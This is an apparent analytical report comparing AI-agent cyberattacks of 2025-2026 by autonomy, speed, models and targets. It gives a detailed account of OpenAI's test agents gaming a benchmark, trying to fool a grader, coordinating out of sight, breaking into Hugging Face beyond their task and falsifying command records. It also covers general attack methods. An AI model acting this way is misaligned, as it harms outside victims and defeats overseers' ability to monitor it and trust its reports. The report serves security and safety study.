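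A rough calculation shows why a common tool is weak evidence that the same person ran two attacks. Suppose the chance of that was 2 percent before considering tools, and a third of all attackers with AI agents use Hermes. One person running both attacks would probably use Hermes both times, while an unrelated second attacker would use it a third of the time. Learning that both attacks used Hermes therefore triples the odds from 1:49 to 3:49, or about 6 percent. If both attacks instead shared a feature that only one attacker in 10,000 had, the probability would rise above 99 percent.

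Hunt.io had evidence closer to that rarer kind when it linked the Hong Kong server to two others. All three presented certificates with the same distinctive structure, and copies of Hades were programmed to contact two of them. No published evidence of this kind connects the Taiwan operation to either of the other cases. The AI Incident Database lists the Taiwan and Thai cases as separate incidents, but it might list attacks on different victims separately even if the attacker were the same.

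The Taiwan and Thai operations both targeted governments at around the same time and left Chinese-language clues, so a common operator is more plausible for them than for Taiwan and knaithe. But Hunt.io has only low to medium confidence that the Thai operator speaks Chinese or knows the language well. Part of its case is that the server hosted a controller for the ShadowPad malware in 2025, yet the company says a certificate from that period is unrelated to the intrusion. Comparing server addresses in Dream's archive with those Hunt.io published would be a better test of a common operator than comparing frameworks.

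Anyone can install Hermes, so the basic means for such attacks are widely available. Tenable goes further and argues that knaithe independently built "comparable tooling" to the Taiwan system, and that the barrier to such attacks is therefore collapsing, but the tooling doesn't look comparable. The Taiwan system coordinated up to eight sub-agents, scored possible routes and rechecked its findings, while Unit 42 describes one agent working through a few products in turn. The Taiwan agents also got into 85 accounts, while knaithe's agent didn't get into anything. Both operations used Hermes, so the framework can't explain that difference, but the added software, the model or the targets could.

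### The five answers

The answers below for knaithe cover only the agent's session on May 7. On the scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the recorded work in both cases would be L3 if the operator was watching and L4 if not.

| Question | Thai finance ministry | Knaithe's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target? | Almost certainly a person, who also directed the agent to a folder of documents | Knaithe set the initial task; the agent chose n8n and which systems to test |
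| Who chose the next step? | The operator chose at least some steps; the logs don't show how many the agent chose | The agent, as far as the session shows |
| Who approved each new stage? | Unknown; YOLO mode removed approval for individual commands, but the operator could have reviewed results between tasks | Nobody, as far as the session shows |
| Who ran the commands? | Hermes ran the recorded survey; it is unclear who ran the other attack programs | Hermes |
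| Who corrected errors? | Unknown | The agent recognized why its attacks failed but found no working alternative |

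## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI's staff didn't know about it. In the cases described above, someone wanted a victim's systems attacked. Even knaithe, whose agent chose which software to target, had given it a hacking task.

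The case also has better evidence than most. Hugging Face had its own records, OpenAI had the agents' logs, and outside investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analyzed about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

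### What the test asked for

The test, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, each task specifies a program and a known flaw that the agent must use to take control of it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The task is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs because the named flaw doesn't give control. The test's developers didn't intend this. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

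Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. So they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got a perfect score without attacking Hugging Face by submitting the answers they already had.

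### From a restricted dataset to Hugging Face's servers

On the morning of July 9 (all times are UTC), one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that held records of another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked on the message board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. The next morning, a second agent found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them.

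Early on July 11, the second agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server return private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from that first server to administrator-level access in several groups of linked servers in under 13 hours.

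About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 already established on the message board when it began, more than 90 percent soon joined, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority of those taking the test. But most of the others never used the message board, so their absence doesn't show they would have declined.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private datasets. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

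The agents attacked Hugging Face from a workspace that another outside victim had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the workspace open, so anyone on the internet could run code in it.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, when activity had already fallen sharply, so the attack's length is weak evidence of how quickly the company could have contained it at full strength.

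### What the agents were after

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the grader. The researchers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

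An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had little time to check it, so the percentages are rough. The two explanations are also similar, since either way the agents were trying to get a better score. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. One important coordinator reasoned only that it might find other agents' hidden logs there and that these could contain something new.

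The agents often recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period up to July 13, so the investigation didn't cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

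The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts because they were too long for people to read. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that this method would fail completely if the models were covering for one another. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain such falsifications. The falsifications that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests.

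These are good reasons for caution about the agents' motives, but they cast much less doubt on the basic facts, which OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm. Dream and Sysdig had something to sell when they announced their cases, whereas OpenAI was admitting that its own models had broken into another company. OpenAI's praise for the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" partly promotes its products, but that would be a weak motive for inventing a break-in.

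### What was public before the Taiwan disclosure

The Hugging Face attack began about a week after the Taiwan operation but became public almost four weeks before that operation did. On July 16, Hugging Face described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", and on July 29, Fortune (2026) called it the "first significant autonomous AI hack".

| Date in 2026 | Distance from August 12 | What became public |
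|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 27 days before | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face; the operator and model were unknown |
| July 21 | 22 days before | The agents were OpenAI's, and they were taking a test |
| July 27–28 | 16 to 15 days before | Hugging Face's detailed timeline; OpenAI's statement that it had never meant to release the unnamed model |
| August 5 | 7 days before | The agents had coordinated on a message board |
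| August 26 | 14 days after | The investigators' count of agents and analysis of their reasoning; OpenAI's full report |

The security company Elastic dates the timeline to July 27, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the disclosure to August 5. So when Dream announced the Taiwan case, readers could already know that agents had picked an outside victim themselves, but they couldn't yet read the evidence on how the agents chose it.

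The early statements also show the limits of what a victim can learn from its own side of an attack. Hugging Face correctly said that AI agents had carried out the break-in. But it reported the break-in to the police and wrongly suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Even the later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to "an autonomous AI agent". Investigators later counted hundreds of agents.

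### Choosing a target and carrying out an attack

"Fully autonomous" can mean that agents carry out an attack without help, from the first survey to the theft, or that they decide whose systems to attack.

An operator could give agents the name of a bus company, leave for a week and return to find that they had stolen its payroll records. The agents would have carried out the attack with complete autonomy, but they would not have chosen the victim. An agent could also choose the target but have little autonomy in the attack. For example, someone might ask it to fill in a spreadsheet, and it might propose taking the missing figures from the bus company's server. The person might then approve every command without asking whose server it was.

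The Taiwan agents came close to the first example. They found many systems on their own, but people gave them the hostile purpose and almost certainly the first portal. OpenAI's agents had both kinds of autonomy. A person gave each of them a program to attack inside the test, and they went on to break into Hugging Face, which the test didn't name.

People were still partly responsible for the agents' choice. OpenAI had told them to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and had given many of them impossible tasks. It had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. But the hacking test can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI reports that in May an agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a protein database file it needed for an unrelated task.

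### The five questions, compared with Taiwan

| Question | Hugging Face | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target? | The test named programs to attack; the agents chose Hugging Face | Almost certainly a person at first; the agents found many later targets |
| Who chose the next step? | The agents, some of which gave assignments to others | The agents, using a scoring rule that people had written or adopted |
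| Who approved each new stage? | No person | Unknown |
| Who ran the commands? | The agents, through OpenAI's test software | Mostly the agent frameworks |
| Who corrected errors? | The agents, though not their mistaken belief about the grader | Mostly the agents |

Whether people approved each stage is much clearer for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff can't have been approving stages, because the company found evidence of its agents' involvement only on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Staff did make decisions that affected the outcome. On June 27, they traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and decided not to stop it. They paused some tests after an outage in early July and restarted them on July 7. OpenAI says some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

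The agents also sought approval from one another. One found a way to send email from the rented workspace and asked the message board whether it should write to the owner of a restricted dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. These differed from the approval points in the other cases because no person could have answered.

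OpenAI's agents divided the work among themselves, without a person designing the arrangement. A few took it upon themselves to coordinate and assign tasks, while others chose their own part of the attack. The agents sometimes overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to wait. In the Taiwan attack, the attackers' software assigned the work.

On the scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, this is L4, because people found out only afterwards. The Taiwan operation could be L3 or L4.

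### Whether the case belongs in the comparison

The argument for leaving the break-in out of the comparison is that there was no attacker. Nobody planned to use Hugging Face's data, and Willison (2026) calls the episode an "accidental cyberattack". Few criminals could also have reproduced the conditions in July. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, with safeguards off, and OpenAI could afford to run tens of thousands of agents, many for days. Treating the case as evidence of what attackers can do would therefore exaggerate the threat at the time.

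That objection is weaker for the remaining 5 percent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to the public with its safeguards on. One of those agents repeated another agent's method and ran commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI warns that attackers may come to use large groups of agents in the same way.

The argument for including the case is that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test that had not agreed to take part. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace theirs. The break-in also counts as an AI-orchestrated intrusion, whether or not anyone intended it. Cotra, giving a personal view, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

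The Hugging Face break-in is useful for comparing autonomy because it is the clearest example of agents choosing a victim and attacking it without a person's involvement. Since the attackers were OpenAI's test agents, the case should not count toward an estimate of what criminals or governments were doing with AI in July 2026.

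## Autonomy, speed, models and targets side by side

The table lists the nine cases roughly in the order they began. "Confirmed outcome" means what the investigators found evidence of. Hugging Face is the only victim that has published its own detailed account.

| Case | Dates | Target | Underlying model | Agent framework | Human role | Main speed figure | Confirmed outcome | Source of evidence |
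|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign | About a month in mid-2025 | At least 17 organizations | Claude | Claude Code | Gave frequent instructions | At least 17 targets in a month | Data theft from several organizations; payments unknown | Anthropic's records |
| GTG-1002 | Detected September 2025 | About 30 organizations | Claude | Claude Code, with a custom coordinating program | Chose targets and approved main stages | 1–4 hours of agent work to break in | Up to four break-ins | Anthropic's records |
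| Mexico | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Nine government organizations | Claude; GPT-4.1 for analysis | Claude Code | Sent a prompt for every 4.9 commands | 40 minutes from Claude's refusal to running code on a server | Large thefts, which some victims deny | Exposed files that Gambit and Trend Micro studied |
| Firewall campaign | January 11 to February 18, 2026 | Exposed firewalls in over 55 countries | Probably DeepSeek and Claude | Custom programs and a coding agent | Ran many commands personally | Over 600 devices in 39 days | Access to over 600 devices | Exposed files that Amazon studied |
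| Knaithe's agent | May 7, 2026 | Langflow and n8n servers | DeepSeek | Hermes | Gave one initial task | Unknown | No break-in by the agent | Exposed files that Unit 42 studied |
| Thailand | From June 2026 or earlier | Finance ministry | Unknown | Hermes | Set at least some tasks | Unknown | Access to at least one server; theft unknown | Exposed files that Hunt.io studied |
| JADEPUFFER | Before July 1, 2026, and again in July | One organization's database server | Unknown | Unknown | Set up the operation and chose the victim | 31 seconds to repair a failed login | Encrypted settings and deleted databases | Sysdig's monitoring |
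| Taiwan | July 1–4, 2026 | Government systems | Unknown | Hermes and OpenClaw | Almost certainly set the first target; approvals unknown | 85 accounts in four days | Theft of about 2,500 personnel records; the government confirmed only an attack | Exposed files that Dream studied |
| Hugging Face | July 9–13, 2026 | Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI's test software | Set a hacking test that didn't name the victim | Under 13 hours from first server to administrator access | Commands run on 41 servers; copies of private data | Records from OpenAI and Hugging Face, plus an outside investigation |

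### Rankings on the five questions

The next table ranks the cases on each question, with 1 for the case in which agents did the most. An equals sign marks a tie, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to rank the case. The ranks are judgments, and a reader could reasonably swap cases ranked next to each other.

| Case | Sets the target | Chooses the next step | Approves new stages | Runs the commands | Corrects errors |
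|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| Knaithe's agent | 2 | 1= | 2 | 1= | 6= |
| Taiwan | 3 | 3 | ? | 5= | 1 |
| JADEPUFFER | 6= | 4 | ? | 1= | 2= |
| GTG-1002 | 6= | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6= |
| Extortion campaign | 4= | 6= | 3= | 5= | 5 |
| Mexico | 4= | 6= | 3= | 7 | 4 |
| Firewall campaign | 6= | 8 | 3= | 8 | 8 |
| Thailand | 6= | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The ranks of JADEPUFFER and knaithe's agent vary the most between columns. JADEPUFFER ties for first on running commands but ties for last on setting the target, because a person chose the victim. Knaithe's agent ranks first or second in the other columns but sixth on correcting errors, because it never found a working alternative. GTG-1002 ranks slightly above Taiwan on running commands, because the Taiwanese government's statement does not rule out some manual work. But it ranks last on approval, because it is the only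 case with built-in approval points. If the cases were ranked by how often a person stepped in, GTG-1002 would place well above Mexico, where the operator typed about 22 prompts a day.

Attacks that rank high on autonomy are not necessarily the most dangerous. Knaithe's agent never broke into any system, while the closely supervised operation in Mexico produced the largest reported theft. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the cases in its September 2026 report, calling autonomy and harm "separate axes". In several of the most serious compromises in that report, a person directed every step.

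Taiwan's rank on approval depends on whether the operator started each wave. If the operator did, Taiwan would belong near GTG-1002, and if nobody did, it would join Hugging Face and knaithe's agent at the top. Dream called it a "near-autonomous attack", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream also wrote that the system could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention", but that refers to choosing the next step and correcting errors, and such a system can still wait for permission between waves.

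Tenable also uses the term "near-autonomous" and supports it with a quote from Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore. But the human work he lists, such as defining the objectives and assembling the framework, could all have happened before July 1.

### Why the percentages do not fit on one scale

Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in GTG-1002, and later described the figure as a share of tasks. Gambit's 75 percent for Mexico is a share of the commands run on victims' systems. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how many commands each task took.

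Suppose the agents in the bus company theft complete 20 tasks by running 400 commands, and the operator completes four more by setting the target and approving three stages. The agents have then done 83 percent of the tasks and run 100 percent of the commands. Mexico's 75 percent is a share of commands, so it should be compared with the 100 percent, which shows a wide gap. Comparing it with the 83 percent would make the two operations look nearly alike.

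The two estimates also leave out different work: apparently the choice of targets for GTG-1002, and anything on the operator's own machine for Mexico.

Dream did not publish a percentage for how much of the Taiwan attack the agents carried out on their own, and the lack of one doesn't show that the attack was fully autonomous. Calculating it would require knowing how many commands the agents ran and how often a person intervened, and Dream has published neither. Anthropic's statement that agents did "nearly all of the work" in one theft of login tokens can't be converted to a percentage for the same reason.

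Only the Mexican case has published counts of both prompts and commands. If other investigators released the same two numbers, readers could roughly compare commands per prompt across cases.

### Comparing speed

Campaign length is not very informative. The Taiwan operation took four days, compared with about 50 for the one in Mexico. The criminals in Anthropic's September report who attacked roughly thirty AI companies also took about four days. They found one route that worked and repeated it against every company with small changes, so much of their speed came from reuse. Reuse also explains much of the speed with which 84 accounts opened a second system in Taiwan.

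Rates per day are somewhat better for comparison if the units match. The table adds a French-speaking hacktivist from the September report, who got into at least 14 of 42 targets while using stolen access keys for about a month.

| Case | What the investigators counted | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 85 accounts | 4 days | 21 |
| Hugging Face | 41 servers | About 2 days | About 20 |
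| Firewall campaign | Over 600 devices | 39 days | At least 15 |
| Extortion campaign | At least 17 organizations attacked | About 30 days | 0.6 |
| Hacktivist | At least 14 organizations entered | About 30 days | 0.5 |
| Mexico | 9 organizations entered | About 50 days | 0.2 |

The rates for accounts, servers and firewalls are similar, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they measure different things. The time taken to enter each organization is a better comparison. The hacktivist entered one about every two days, while the operator in Mexico took five or six days for each. This difference is probably due more to the victims than to the agents, since the hacktivist targeted political parties, media and think tanks, while the Mexican victims included the federal tax authority and whole state governments. The Taiwan attack can't be compared this way because nobody has published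 the number of agencies its agents entered.

The attackers who stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organizations in 34 hours apparently took them from a single store at a software provider they had already breached. So the theft was closer to one break-in than to 40, which helps explain why it looks much faster than any of these.

Error recovery times are more consistent. JADEPUFFER's agent rebuilt its failed account in 31 seconds. In the second attack, it wrote seven versions of a program in about five and a half minutes, or one every 47 seconds. In Mexico, Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes, or about once every 53 seconds. Only the 31-second repair is known to have been followed by a success. The speeds were similar even though the operator in Mexico supervised Claude closely and nobody is known to have supervised JADEPUFFER's agent. Fast repairs therefore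 seem to be a general feature of these models and frameworks, and a poor guide to how much a person was involved. No comparable time is available for Taiwan.

None of the nine cases has a human baseline, because nobody has timed a human team on the same systems. Anthropic tries to assess what it calls uplift, the difference AI makes to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but for speed it publishes only times for operations that used AI, such as breaches completed in two to three hours. The nearest thing to a baseline is the separate campaign in which scripts and more than 20 human affiliates compromised over 86,000 Fortinet devices. It shows that attackers can compromise very large numbers of devices without AI agents, but not how long a person would need to work through one unfamiliar network.

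### From hosted models to interchangeable ones

In both 2025 cases, the attackers used Claude through Anthropic's service, where the company could read their requests and ban their accounts. By early 2026, attackers were combining models from different providers. Those in Mexico used Claude and GPT-4.1, and those in the firewall campaign probably used Claude and DeepSeek. Three of the cases from May to July involved Hermes, which works with almost any model, and the model is unknown in two of them.

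The apparent move away from hosted commercial models partly reflects how the cases came to light. Anthropic discovered the 2025 cases by monitoring Claude, so it could only have found attackers who used Claude. Investigators found most of the later cases because attackers had left files exposed, which can happen whichever model they use.

Attackers also kept using commercial models, and Anthropic was still disrupting misuse of Claude in August 2026. Check Point Research describes another operation, Bissa Scanner, which compromised more than 900 systems. Its operator ran OpenClaw on a Claude Sonnet model through Anthropic's standard paid interface. The scanner broke into the systems, while the AI helped with the scanner's code and ranked the access obtained. On criminal forums, the same researchers found some users recommending downloaded models to avoid monitoring and others calling commercial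 models effective.

What a provider can do about an attacker depends on how the attacker gets access to the model. A provider can investigate and ban an attacker who has an ordinary account. If the attacker uses a stolen key, cutting it off also cuts off the customer who owns it. One criminal in the September report used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, no provider sees the requests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

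Detection then depends on the victim, and sources disagree about how well that works. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers attacks by current agent frameworks noisy and easy to detect. Check Point Research wrote in May that commands run by AI look enough like skilled human activity to evade current behavioral controls. Tenable thinks agents' traffic closely resembles legitimate security testing.

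Part of the disagreement is probably about two different tasks, detecting an attack and identifying whether AI is running it. A defender can notice and block thousands of login attempts without knowing whether an agent, a script or a person is making them, but counting AI attacks requires knowing which it is. Once attackers are inside with a valid password, there may be much less unusual activity to notice.

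Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and publicly attributed the break-in to AI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But it was dealing with about 700 agents, which are probably easier to notice than the eight or fewer that worked at a time in the Taiwan attack.

Most attackers also used models well below the strongest available. The hackers in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos. The group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. The Hugging Face break-in is the exception, since most of its agents ran on an unreleased model with safeguards off.

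### Targets and the ways in

The attackers in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand each apparently wanted data from a particular government. GTG-1002's operators also chose specific victims, but most were companies. The firewall campaign and knaithe's session targeted anyone who had left the right kind of system exposed. The extortion campaign falls in between, because the criminal scanned widely and then concentrated on the most promising organizations.

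Governments outside these cases have also lost data to attackers using agents. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. A Chinese-speaking group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from an agency in Southeast Asia.

Trey Ford, quoted by Tenable, is right that the Taiwan attack was not the first AI-driven attack on a government. But he also called it "the first one we've heard about", which is wrong unless he meant a nearly autonomous attack, because Gambit had announced the Mexican break-ins in February.

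Attackers got in by similar methods across different kinds of victim. They guessed passwords in Taiwan and in the firewall campaign, and used known software flaws in Mexico and against the Langflow server in the JADEPUFFER case. OpenAI's agents used credentials left exposed online. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the Taiwan agents "invented nothing new". In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

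Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, but the hacktivist got into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, using an attack developed with Claude. A Chinese-speaking group had agents search network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also tried to break into similar appliances belonging to governments.

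Anthropic's statement can still be true if "technique" means a general type of attack. But the distinction is little help to the owner of a vulnerable system, because a flaw that nobody has reported has no update to fix it, even if its type is familiar.

### Whether Taiwan was an outlier

Anthropic's September report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, helps show whether the Taiwan attack was unusual. Anthropic found that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations described, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

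Anthropic places the operations on a range of autonomy. In the least autonomous, attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant. In the middle, Claude ran commands on victims' networks while a person made every targeting decision. In the most autonomous, groups of agents surveyed, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. Three of the actors Anthropic tracks, including the hacktivist, ran operations of this kind. The Taiwan operation, as Dream describes it, would also belong in this group. It is unknown whether its operator reviewed the stolen data, but a person could easily have done so after July 4 without leaving a trace in the archive.

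The Russian group's autonomy also varied by task. People chose each target, but agents tested whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt any that was detected until it no longer was. Operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In correcting errors, the agents were at least as autonomous as anything in the Taiwan attack.

These findings show that there were other cases like Taiwan's, but a selection of notable cases can't show how common such operations are, and Anthropic gave no figure for "a majority". Some of the most automated activity wasn't hacking. One group had 13 agents that ran on a schedule with no person involved, collecting material such as public military documents and social media posts.

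The second assessment is the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24. The agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks originally built for security testing. Martin quotes its conclusion that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency said the frameworks work faster than human attackers who lack them, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. It thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

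The Taiwan attack fits most of this description, including the ordinary weaknesses. One difference is how far the agents got. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the British incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people. The Taiwan agents went on to move laterally and exfiltrate data. Agents in the British incidents may have done so too, but the published descriptions don't include how many did.

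The size of the rise is also unclear because the accounts of the agency's statement don't give the number of incidents. On November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise going back to September. Both could be true if attackers were switching to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Victims' reports may also have taken several weeks to reach the agency.

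The software also differed. The NCSC named six frameworks and said Artex was getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The Taiwan operator had combined two general assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, neither of which is among the six, and added custom decision software. Dream said this took more work than "just" running a model, according to CyberScoop. By the fall, attackers could download frameworks already designed for hacking. Anthropic's September report also mentions PentAGI, another of the six, so some attackers had done this earlier.

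In August, Tenable forecast that similar frameworks would probably be used against targets outside Taiwan within three to six months. The British rise falls within that period, but the forecast was safe because the Thai and knaithe cases were already public.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, calls it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. In December, the NCSC made a stronger claim about the technology itself in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post can be consistent with the NCSC's November finding that nothing was novel, which described attacks that had already happened, many of them probably run on cheap open models. The strongest models can do more than those attackers could, so that finding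 may not hold once attackers get access to models that strong.
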